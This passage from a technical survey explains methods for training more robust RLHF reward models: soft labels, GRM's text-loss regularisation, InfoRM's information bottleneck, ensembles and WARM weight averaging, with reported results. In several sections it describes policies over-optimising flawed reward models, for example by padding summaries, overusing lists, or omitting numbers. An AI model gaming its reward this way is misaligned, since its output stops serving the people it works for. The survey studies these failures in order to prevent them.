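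The 10% of pairs with the highest preference strength caused a different problem. The training loss quickly approached zero while the validation loss rose, which the researchers attribute to the model learning superficial patterns. Soft labels improved performance considerably, even though these pairs had the most reliable labels. Smoothing helped by keeping the reward gaps from growing. Verhoeven and colleagues likewise found the most memorisation on pairs with a clear preference.

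On the full dataset, the researchers compared the ordinary pairwise loss with variants that used flipping, smoothing of the negative-strength pairs, and a margin equal to the preference strength. (The paper prints the margin outside the logistic function, where it would have no effect on training, so reproducing the method requires subtracting it from the gap inside the function.) The ordinary model and the one with only a margin reached the highest accuracy on the original validation labels, but their accuracy fell after peaking at about 4,500 steps. It also fluctuated on GPT-4's labels and on the pairs where both sets of labels agreed. The models with flipped or smoothed labels were stable on all three sets and performed better overall.

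The researchers then trained policies with PPO and no KL penalty. The policy's KL divergence rose rapidly late in training and fluctuated with the ordinary and margin-only reward models, but rose steadily with the corrected labels. In GPT-4 evaluations, the corrections clearly improved answers to harmful prompts, with a smaller gain on helpful prompts.

Ten reward models trained on the same data make correlated errors. If most labellers preferred confident but wrong answers, all ten models would probably learn that preference and vote to flip the labels of the careful minority. Each model was also trained on the pairs it voted on, which biases it towards their existing labels. A developer could reduce this bias by splitting the data so that models vote only on pairs they weren't trained on, but this wouldn't remove biases that run through the whole dataset.

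### Soft labels from several annotators

If several people judge the same pair of answers, the share who prefer one answer can serve as its target. If three out of five prefer it, the target is 0.6, and the loss is lowest when its reward is about 0.4 higher than the other answer's. Unlike label smoothing, this method gives softer targets to pairs that people disagree on than to pairs they agree on.

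Unanimous pairs are still a problem, because five votes out of five give a target of 1, which requires an infinite reward gap. Even if only 73.1% of people prefer A, three annotators are unanimous about 41% of the time. Adding one imaginary vote to each side keeps the gap finite. Five votes out of five then become six out of seven, which gives a gap of 1.8.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared vote shares with hard majority-vote labels. The table shows results for pairwise reward models with 3 billion parameters. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

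| Training data | Test | Accuracy, vote shares | Accuracy, majority vote | Brier, vote shares | Brier, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref (8,000 pairs) | RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref (8,000 pairs) | PPE human preferences | 59.3% | 57.1% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 (20,000 pairs) | RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| HelpSteer3 (20,000 pairs) | PPE human preferences | 60.9% | 60.3% | 0.267 | 0.285 |

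Vote shares did better than majority votes in three of the four comparisons. The exception was RewardBench, where most pairs have a clearly better answer, so information about disagreement matters less. With a third dataset, PersonalLLM, the two kinds of label gave almost the same accuracy on the PPE test, 59.2% and 59.5%, but the test loss was 0.729 with vote shares and 1.251 with majority votes. A model that gave every answer the same score would have a loss of 0.693, so vote shares removed most, but not all, of the loss above that level.

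The researchers also used reward models trained on MultiPref to select answers from a 1-billion-parameter policy and to train that policy. A 13-billion-parameter gold model then scored the answers. The two kinds of label gave similar results with best-of-n, but under PPO, which is sensitive to the size of reward gaps, the majority-vote model led to a rapid decline in the gold score.

A vote share can't show why people disagree. Two almost identical answers might split the votes 50–50, and so might a very short answer and a very detailed one. As Fang and colleagues point out, a pairwise model can represent disagreement only by narrowing the gap between the two answers' scores, so it treats both cases alike.

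Data with several votes per pair is also scarce. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) required at least two judgements per pair, which excluded most comparisons in one dataset because only one person had labelled them. With two votes, the only possible targets are 0.5 and 1. For another dataset, the paper used the preferences of several reward models with different objectives as votes, which is cheaper but measures disagreement between models instead of between people.

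### Distillation from another reward model

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. If a teacher reward model scores two answers Δ_T apart, it can supply σ(Δ_T) as the target, and the student's loss is then smallest when its own gap is also Δ_T. If the teacher supplies only the winner, gaps of 0.1 and 5 produce the same label. *RM-Distiller* (2026) criticises this common practice of using language models as black-box classifiers because it discards how strongly the teacher prefers an answer.

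A student trained on the teacher's probabilities also learns its overconfidence. If temperature scaling on human labels shows that the teacher's score gaps are twice as wide as they should be, a developer can halve them before computing the student's targets. A gap of 5 then gives a target of 92% instead of 99.3%. Rescaling doesn't correct pairs that the teacher ranks in the wrong order.

*Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) applies the same idea to training a small policy. The student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible ranking of a set of answers, so it learns the teacher's confidence as well as its preferred order. Because the student is a policy, the paper is only indirect evidence about distilling reward models.

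### Which kinds of noise each method suits

| Noise in the labels | Most suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental errors, equally likely on every pair | Label smoothing | gaps that the data support become too narrow |
| Disagreement that varies between pairs | Vote shares from several annotators | too few votes to estimate the share |
| Isolated errors among many similar, correct pairs | Voting by reward models, then flipping or smoothing | loss of correct but unusual labels |
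| Rare comparisons that the model learns slowly | Iterative data smoothing | the model's early mistakes become targets |
| The same error on most pairs of one kind | New labels from people instructed to avoid it | cost |

How much softening is worthwhile also depends on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues fitted a curve to the benefit of extra comparisons and found that random label noise worsened the fit only slightly. They suggest that the noise averages out once there are enough comparisons. They also trained for only one pass over the data, so the proxies had little opportunity to memorise reversed labels. A developer who trains for one epoch on 300,000 varied comparisons therefore probably has less to gain from softer labels than one who trains for several epochs on 5,000.

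More data doesn't average out errors that all go in the same direction. In the WildReward data, users had reacted badly to correct refusals. Softening the labels with a fixed ε would have made the model less confident that refusals were bad, but the model would still have ranked them too low.

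## Preserving the language model's internal features

Softer labels and penalties on the scores both regularise a reward model's output. Developers can also regularise the hidden states from which the model computes its scores. Pretraining gives a language model features that describe many kinds of text, and training it on a narrow set of comparisons can damage features it needs to score responses to new prompts.

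### How fine-tuning distorts features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) measured this damage in image classifiers. It compared fine-tuning, which trains the network and a new head together, with linear probing, which freezes the network and trains only the head. Fine-tuning was more accurate on new images from the training source (85.1% against 82.9%) but less accurate on images from other sources (59.3% against 66.2%), such as photographs when the classifier had been trained on sketches.

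A very small reward model shows how this can happen. Suppose its only pretrained feature is h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where x₁ measures an answer's accuracy, x₂ measures how well its code runs, and b₁ and b₂ both start at 1. The score is v · h, and the head v starts at 0. The correct score is 2(x₁ + x₂), and training minimises the squared error, as in the paper's theory. No training prompt asks for code, so x₂ is always 0 during training.

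Linear probing raises v to 2, which makes the score correct for code as well. Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together until their product is 2, at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. Fine-tuning never updates the weight b₂, so working code counts for 1.25 instead of 2. An answer with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 scores 2, which is higher than the 1.5 given to an answer with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.2, even though the second answer should score 2.4.

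The distortion arises because the head starts far from its correct values and the features change while the head is learning them. It doesn't depend on large early gradients from a randomly initialised head, since the theorem assumes infinitely small training steps and also holds for a head that starts at zero, which at first passes no gradient into the network.

Stopping early therefore helps only a little. Fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy on the unfamiliar images even when the researchers used that accuracy to choose the stopping point and learning rate, while linear probing reached 67.1%. Training the head first and then the whole network worked much better, reaching 85.7% on familiar images and 68.9% on unfamiliar ones. In one test, it moved the features almost 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. In the small example, v would already be 2 when the rest of the network started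 to train, so no error would remain to distort b₁.

The theory covers linear networks with good pretrained features and a large change in the data. When the new images closely resembled the training images, fine-tuning beat linear probing, 92.3% to 82.7%. The theory also predicts that fine-tuning moves the features of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. In real networks it did, but only about 13% more.

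### The Generalizable Reward Model

Developers normally discard a language model's output matrix when they attach the scalar head. In the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), Yang and colleagues keep it, so that two heads share the same hidden states. One produces the score and the other predicts text. The loss is

L = (1 − α) · L_pairwise + α · L_text,

with α = 0.01 by default. The text loss discourages changes to the hidden states that would make the model worse at predicting text. It has three variants:

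- **DPO:** the text head trains with the DPO loss on the same comparisons, which requires a frozen copy of the original model.
- **DPO without a reference:** the same loss without the frozen copy, which saves memory.
- **SFT (supervised fine-tuning):** the text head learns to make the preferred answer more probable, with the loss −log σ(β · log π(y_w|x)) and β = 0.1.

The SFT formula is close to ordinary text prediction despite its unusual form. If an answer's log-probability, summed over its tokens, is −200, the loss is almost exactly 0.1 × 200 = 20, or one tenth of the usual text-prediction loss. The researchers also tried the usual loss with α reduced to a tenth, and it performed about as well, as expected from this calculation.

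GRM does not limit the scores, because the text loss doesn't restrain the scoring head.

### Where the method departs from its derivation

Yang and colleagues derive the text loss from a contest between the reward model and a policy. The reward model minimises

L_pairwise + γ · max over π of [ average score under π − β · KL(π, π_ref) ].

The second term is large if a policy could earn high scores without moving far from the reference model. This maximum equals β · log Z(x), from the closed form for the best policy, where Z(x) is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's answers. In the earlier example with three answers and β = 1, log Z is 0.28 for the correct scores and 1.68 if the flawed answer scores 6, so the derived penalty would act directly on that error.

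The derivation then shifts the rewards so that preferred answers have an average reward of zero. This doesn't change the pairwise loss, which depends only on differences between rewards. Up to a constant, the penalty becomes −β · log π_opt(y_w|x), a text-prediction loss for the optimal policy. A fraction of the pairwise loss can likewise be rewritten as a DPO loss.

In the derivation, the scores fully determine π_opt. GRM replaces π_opt with the text head, which shares only the hidden states with the scores. Making the preferred answer more probable under the text head doesn't necessarily lower any other answer's score, so the flawed answer could keep its score of 6. The researchers relaxed the link between the scores and the text probabilities because calculating Z(x) requires averaging over many possible answers. They also let the weights of the two text losses vary independently, and each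 practical variant uses only one of these losses.

One experiment suggests that the benefit comes largely from preserving features. The researchers trained the text head on web pages, papers and books instead of the preferred answers. With 400,000 comparisons, a 2-billion-parameter model did about as well as the standard GRM. With 40,000, it scored 74.5% on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which is halfway between an ordinary reward model (70.3%) and the standard GRM (78.7%). It achieved this gain even though general text contains no information about which answer a labeller preferred.

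### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

The main experiments trained models for two epochs on 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of comparisons. The next table gives accuracy in percent for the 2-billion-parameter models. "Same source" means held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot answers.

| Method | Same source, 40K | HHH, 40K | MT-Bench, 40K | Same source, 400K | HHH, 400K | MT-Bench, 400K |
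|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Pairwise loss | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Margin | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 | 72.6 |
| Label smoothing | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 |
| Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| GRM, DPO | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 |
| GRM, DPO without reference | 71.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 79.7 | 73.0 |
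| GRM, SFT | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

When trained on 400,000 pairs, the SFT variant was more accurate than the ordinary model by 1.1 points on held-out pairs from the training source and by 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment. When trained on only 40,000 pairs, it still beat the ordinary model trained on 400,000 on both unfamiliar tests, and came within 0.6 points of it on the held-out pairs. A developer who checked only the held-out pairs would have missed most of the benefit. The result weakens the argument that more data makes explicit regularisation unnecessary.

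The researchers tested two sizes of reward model on RewardBench. GRM's default scoring head has a hidden layer, while the "linear" versions use an ordinary scalar head and α = 0.001.

| Method | 2B, 40K | 2B, 400K | 7B, 40K | 7B, 400K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise loss | 64.5 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 76.3 |
| Margin | 66.1 | 70.2 | 62.8 | 74.5 |
| Label smoothing | 61.1 | 70.6 | 72.1 | 76.3 |
| Ensemble of three | 65.2 | 71.0 | 69.3 | 76.6 |
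| GRM, SFT | 66.8 | 70.8 | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| GRM, DPO without reference | 66.6 | 70.2 | 78.6 | 78.0 |
| GRM linear, SFT | 69.5 | 71.5 | 78.3 | 79.5 |
| GRM linear, DPO without reference | 61.7 | 70.2 | 77.8 | 78.3 |

The SFT variant produced the largest gain, raising the 7-billion-parameter model's score with 40,000 pairs from 68.2% to 78.4%. About half of the gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 78.6%. Reasoning scores varied widely in this setting, from 43.6% with a margin to 79.7% with label smoothing, so part of the gain may not be specific to GRM. Only one GRM result was below its baseline. The linear version without a reference fell to 61.7% on the smaller model because its reasoning accuracy was 51.2%, compared with the baseline's 64.8%. The tables give no standard errors, so differences of a point or two mean little.

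In a larger test, the researchers trained all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model for one epoch. It scored 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for a published reward model trained from the same starting point on the same data.

### Freezing, adapters and lower learning rates

Freezing the network prevents distortion completely but limits how much the reward model can learn. In the first table, ten times as much data made no difference to the frozen model's accuracy on test data from the same source as its training data. Freezing is more competitive when data is scarce. With 8,000 pairs, the frozen model beat the ordinary one on HHH-Alignment by 68.8% to 65.1%. The two were level on MT-Bench, and the frozen model was 3.9 points worse on data from the same source. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence of feature distortion, but of the two unfamiliar tests, only HHH-Alignment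 supports them. GRM beat both models on all three tests.

Low-rank adapters are a compromise between freezing the language model and training all its weights. They leave each original weight matrix fixed and add the product of two narrow matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 adapter has about 262,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. This limits the directions in which the weights can move, but not how far. Every trained network in the two tables used rank-32 adapters, including those trained with the plain pairwise loss, so GRM's gains are in addition to any protection the adapters give. Verhoeven and colleagues also saw memorisation in reward models in which only adapters were trained.

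A lower learning rate slows the distortion but doesn't prevent it, since the theorem of Kumar and colleagues already assumes infinitely small steps. Over a fixed number of steps, a lower rate acts much like stopping early, which recovered only 2 of the 7 points by which fine-tuning trailed linear probing. Training the head first takes little compute and did better on images, but the GRM experiments don't include it, so it's unclear from them whether a reward model needs the text loss as well.

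### Selecting answers and training a policy

Yang and colleagues also tested whether GRM reduces over-optimisation. They used each method to train reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In best-of-n with up to 405 answers per prompt, the 7-billion-parameter GRM raised the average gold score by 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary model. Gold scores for some of the other methods levelled off or declined beyond about 150 answers.

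The difference was clearer in reinforcement learning using PPO with no KL penalty. The gold score began to fall early with the other methods but kept rising with GRM. With GPT-4o as the judge on 100 prompts, the GRM policy won 68 comparisons against the ordinary one and lost 27 with the smaller reward models, and won 73 and lost 21 with the larger ones. In one conversation, a user asked how to get a kite into the air. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model described what the user was asking for, while the GRM policy gave step-by-step instructions.

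The researchers then reversed 25% of the training labels at random. The other methods over-optimised more severely, while GRM's gold score peaked above 1.0 and didn't fall much afterwards. They note that random reversals may not resemble real labelling errors, and that they couldn't test models above 10 billion parameters. The gold model and the larger reward models were all fine-tuned from Mistral-7B-Instruct, so they may share errors that the experiment can't detect.

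Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested GRM under harder conditions. They trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on one dataset, Skywork's 80,000 comparisons, and optimised the policy on prompts from another, Unified-Feedback. GRM's gold score still rose in reinforcement learning, but in best-of-n it fell as the number of answers grew. They also report that GRM's training is unstable and sensitive to α, because the scoring and text losses conflict. Yang and colleagues had also found that α = 0.1 generalised worse than smaller values. Zhang, Liu and colleagues have a competing method, which is a reason for some caution about their results. Their gold model was also trained on different comparisons from the proxies, so part of the fall may reflect conflicting preferences in the datasets.

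### Joint training on quality ratings

The competing method also has two heads, but the second predicts ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Its loss is

L = −log σ(Δ) + Σ (predicted rating − actual rating)²,

where the sum runs over the rated qualities. A squared error has a finite minimum even for a single example, so the rating head gives the shared features a fixed target. The pairwise head has its own weights, so its score gaps can still grow.

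In the same test, Zhang and colleagues found that joint training gave higher gold scores than GRM and the other baselines, in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. The pairwise head worked about as well alone as when they averaged it with the predicted ratings, which suggests that the ratings helped by improving the shared features. Averaging two separately trained models helped in reinforcement learning, but in best-of-n it did worse than an ordinary pairwise model.

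Their theorem adds little to this. It guarantees that the average predicted rating is at least c · r − ε, where r is the pairwise score and c and ε are constants. But if the features are bounded, as the theorem assumes, such a bound holds for any two linear heads once ε is large enough. Unless ε is small, the theorem doesn't show that a high score implies high ratings.

The method needs ratings as well as comparisons, though not many. The researchers used only rated answers that also appeared in their comparison data.

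### The information bottleneck

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, take almost the opposite approach to GRM. Instead of preserving the pretrained features, they make the reward model score each answer from as little information as possible. Their objective is to maximise

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y),

where X is the prompt and answer, Y is the preference label, S is a compressed representation of X, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. S should predict the label and contain little else about the text.

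These quantities are hard to calculate, so InfoRM uses a bound. An extra layer turns the last hidden state into up to 128 means μ and standard deviations τ. The model draws a random value for each, s = μ + τ · noise, and a small network turns these values into the score. The loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(Δ) + β · (KL_w + KL_l),

where KL_w and KL_l measure how far the representations of the preferred and rejected answers are from standard normal noise. Each of the 128 values adds ½ · (μ² + τ² − 1 − log τ²), which is zero when μ = 0 and τ = 1. Such a value is pure noise and carries no information about the answer.

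This does restrain the score gaps. Suppose one value has a mean of 1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every rejected one, with τ = 1 and β = 0.1. The penalty is then 0.1 per pair. Every label is consistent, but the noise puts the rejected answer ahead about 8% of the time, so if the final network is linear, the loss is lowest at an average gap of 4. Means of 2 and −2 would raise that gap to 16 but quadruple the penalty.

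The bottleneck's bound replaces I(X; S | Y) with I(X; S), so it also penalises information that predicts the label. The model therefore drops information when the penalty for keeping it outweighs its contribution to predicting preferences. This should remove many incidental details, but not necessarily a bias that helps predict the labels, such as a preference for longer answers.

Miao and colleagues nevertheless present length bias as an example of what InfoRM filters out, because policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than policies trained with an ordinary reward model. This shows that the policies exploited length less, which is valuable, but it doesn't show that the representation contains no information about length.

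In simulations with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, the gold score kept rising with InfoRM, both with clean labels and with 25% of them reversed, but eventually fell with an ordinary reward model. InfoRM also stayed fairly stable when the policy trained on prompts from a different dataset.

With real human comparisons, InfoRM barely changed accuracy on Anthropic's held-out data, from 73.6% to 73.7% for helpfulness and from 72.3% to 72.7% for harmlessness. On unfamiliar data, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 66.6% on AlpacaEval and from 40.6% to 46.9% on TruthfulQA. GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy to one trained with an ordinary reward model and a tuned KL penalty, by 49.0% to 19.5% on helpfulness prompts and 44.3% to 11.4% on harmlessness prompts, with ties making up the rest. All the reward models trained for one epoch, the standard precaution against overfitting, so InfoRM's gains were beyond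 what that precaution achieved alone.

### Using the bottleneck to restrain the policy

The compressed representation can also help to detect over-optimisation. In it, most of the answers that GPT-4 flagged as excessively cautious, repetitive or off the point lay far from the answers the policy had written before reinforcement learning. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's hidden states were a much less reliable sign of over-optimisation.

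Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, turn this pattern into a penalty. They measure an answer's distance from the earlier answers by

D = √( (s − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − m) ),

where m and C are the mean and covariance of the earlier answers' representations. A deviation of 3 counts as 3 in a direction where those answers have a standard deviation of 1, and as 6 where it is 0.5. During reinforcement learning, the policy maximises r − γ · D. For monitoring, the researchers count the share of answers so distant that a normal distribution would produce them less than 1% of the time. About 1% of ordinary answers would cross that line by chance, so only a clearly higher share is a warning.

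The newer experiments are less favourable to InfoRM alone. For Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, the table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each InfoRM policy and how often it preferred a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty.

| Language model | InfoRM alone, wins and losses | With the distance penalty, wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 34.9%, 28.4% | 42.8%, 16.1% |
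| Mistral-7B | 37.6%, 32.9% | 45.2%, 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7%, 37.8% | 33.9%, 27.1% |

InfoRM alone lost with Qwen2.5-7B and narrowly with Llama3-8B (25.1% to 27.3%), although the paper describes its results as consistently superior. It won clearly on helpfulness with all four models. The comparison favours the baseline in one respect, because InfoRM alone had no penalty on the policy.

A fairer test of the distance penalty uses the same InfoRM reward model for both policies and changes only the penalty. On Qwen2.5-7B, the distance penalty beat a KL penalty by 51.2% to 17.0% on helpfulness but only by 31.6% to 27.5% on harmlessness. Miao and colleagues argue that the distance penalty gives the policy more freedom, because it allows new wording as long as the representation stays close to those of earlier answers. The distance penalty can still penalise a good answer of a kind the policy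 didn't write before and miss a bad one whose representation looks ordinary.

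## Using several reward models or a measure of uncertainty

A single score does not show whether it is based on thousands of similar comparisons or on a guess. Developers can check by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and seeing whether they agree. Training on the labels leads the models to similar scores where comparisons are plentiful, but where they are scarce, each model's scores depend more on chance factors such as its random starting weights and the order of its training data, so the models tend to disagree. A developer can then lower the score of an answer on which they disagree.

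### Three models and two answers

Suppose three reward models score two answers from the earlier example, a good one with a true reward of 1 and a flawed one with a true reward of −1. Model 1 greatly overrates the flawed answer.

| | Good answer | Flawed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 6.0 |
| Model 2 | 1.1 | −1.0 |
| Model 3 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Median | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | −1.0 |
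| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.0 | −3.6 |
| Mean − standard deviation | 0.9 | −1.7 |

The mean cuts the flawed answer's score from 6 to 1.5 but still ranks it first. All the other rules rank the good answer first. The variance rule is

r = mean − λ · variance,

where the variance is the average squared distance of the models' scores from their mean, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts.

Most of these rules need the models to share a zero point, which the pairwise loss doesn't provide. If Model 1's scores were all 8 points lower, its score would be the minimum for both answers, and the flawed answer would win with −2.0 against −7.1. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds the centring term to the pairwise loss for this reason. The mean doesn't need a shared zero point, because shifting one model's scores changes both answers' means equally.

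The variance rule also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so overconfident models need a smaller λ.

### A test with a gold reward model

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar and colleagues, was the first study of ensembles against over-optimisation in language models. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the dataset, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds, which changed only the starting weights of the scalar head and the order of the data. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion.

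In best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score above that of the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Selecting answers by the minimum score or the variance rule led to no over-optimisation up to n = 12,500. Selecting by the mean led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, which would be expected if one model's inflated score can still raise an answer's mean enough for it to be chosen.

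Over-optimisation was harder to remove in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule only reduced it. Adding a small penalty (β = 0.01) removed it with almost no loss in gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which held back the policy's improvement. With noisy labels, the reward models' disagreement about the policy's answers grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained on the variance rule.

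Four models did noticeably better than three, and five did about as well as four. The value of λ mattered little within a reasonable range.

Of the five proxies, the one with the highest validation loss was not over-optimised in best-of-n with clean labels, while others with lower losses were. A developer who trained five models and kept the one with the lowest validation loss could therefore have chosen a worse one for selecting answers.

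Coste and colleagues trained every proxy reward model for five epochs instead of the usual one, so some of the gain with noisy labels may come from correcting overfitting that shorter training would have prevented. Their label errors were also random, so the data contained no consistent false preference for all five models to learn.

### Tests with human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons for two of their three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For the third, writing summaries that agree with a news article, they trained the reward models on labels for factual consistency.

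They also pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The models of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size, and built ensembles of five whose members differed either in their pretraining seeds or only in their fine-tuning seeds.

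The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each chose the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one only 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed, and 26% if they didn't. Held-out accuracy didn't show how much of the models' behaviour the preference data had left undetermined.

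The next table shows how often the chosen answer beat an ordinary answer from the policy, according to a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. The ensembles averaged their members' scores.

| Task and reward model size | One model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
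| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Both kinds of ensemble helped, but those whose members had different pretraining seeds helped more. The rule for combining the members' scores made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. In Coste and colleagues' noisy-label results, by contrast, the mean was the weakest rule.

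Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point and showed the limits of ensembles. The table gives the larger reward model's average score for summaries at two KL penalty strengths, again using the mean.

| Reward model size | β | One model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
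| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, weakening the penalty made the summaries worse even with the best ensemble. At 770 million parameters, only the ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds benefited from the weaker penalty. The researchers also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on the preference data, as a judge. Its judgements showed more over-optimisation than the larger reward model's scores did. An evaluator trained on the same comparisons as the reward models can share their errors and so fail to detect them.

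The same problem may affect Anthropic's earlier test, which used reward models trained on two halves of its data. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both models were pretrained on the same text, so the test may have understated over-optimisation.

### Why the models agree on wrong answers

In several cases, every model in an ensemble rewarded the same bad habit:

- **Assistant:** about 8% of the answers in the preference data used a list format, whether labellers had preferred or rejected them. After reinforcement learning, the share was roughly 50% for three of the five single models and for the ensemble.
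- **Reddit summaries:** with the ensemble, summaries became twice as long, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled in length.
- **News summaries:** the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made factual errors less likely but also made the summaries less informative. Ensembles brought only a small improvement on this task.

Labellers slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, so all the models could learn that preference from the same labels. Suppose three reward models add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for each extra sentence. The labels support this for one or two extra sentences, but the policy adds ten, so the models add 9, 10 and 11 points. Taking the minimum gives 9, and the variance rule with λ = 0.5 gives 9.7, so both still reward the padding almost as much as a single model would.

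Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Using different pretraining seeds helps because it gives the models different features to extrapolate from, whereas models that differ only in their fine-tuning seeds start with the same features and so make many of the same errors.

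This also accounts for much of the difference between the two studies. Random label errors don't push five models towards the same mistakes, such as overrating lists or long answers, but human labels and shared pretraining can. Gold-model experiments with random noise therefore probably overstate how well an ensemble would work on human preferences.

### Cheaper ensembles

Few developers can afford to pretrain five language models, and even five fine-tuned copies need five times as much memory and computation as one to score an answer. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three scalar heads on one shared network. In a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, the policy reached a gold score similar to its score with three separate reward models. The shared network needed one epoch of training, while each separate model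 trained for three.

Linear heads on a shared network all use the same hidden states, so if those states don't distinguish a correct proof from a flawed one, no head can. Low-rank adapters allow more variety because each ensemble member can change the hidden states differently. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that earlier work found adapter ensembles more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads.

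### Averaging the weights

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, train several reward models and then average their weights to make one:

φ_average = (φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_M) / M,

where φ_i stands for all the weights of model i. The finished model costs no more to run than a single reward model.

Averaging the weights of two unrelated neural networks normally produces a network that doesn't work, because a given weight can play a different role in each. It works here because all the models start from the same pretrained network, and fine-tuning leaves them close enough to combine. The researchers first train a scalar head on the frozen network and start every reward model with that head, which limits feature distortion. Each run then uses a different data order, a slightly different learning rate and a different dropout rate. Some runs also start from different checkpoints of the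 same supervised fine-tuning. Averaging checkpoints from a single reward model's training worked less well, because they were either too similar or, if early, too inaccurate.

Ramé and colleagues claim that averaging weights reduces the memorisation of wrong labels, while averaging scores does not. A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's score contains products of a feature weight a and a head weight b. Two models both learn a real quality with a = b = 1 in the same position, so the averaged model keeps the full contribution of 1. Both also memorise the same wrong label, but in different positions:

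| | First position (a, b) | Second position (a, b) | Effect of the memorised label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Average of the scores | | | 1 |
| Average of the weights | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |

If six models each used a different position, the effect would fall to one sixth. The example depends on the product of two weights. If only a linear head varied, averaging the weights would give exactly the same scores as averaging the models' outputs.

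In summarisation experiments, a policy trained with an averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to the preference model the researchers used as a judge. Averaging more models raised the policy's peak quality and delayed the later collapse in quality, with ten models better than six and six better than two.

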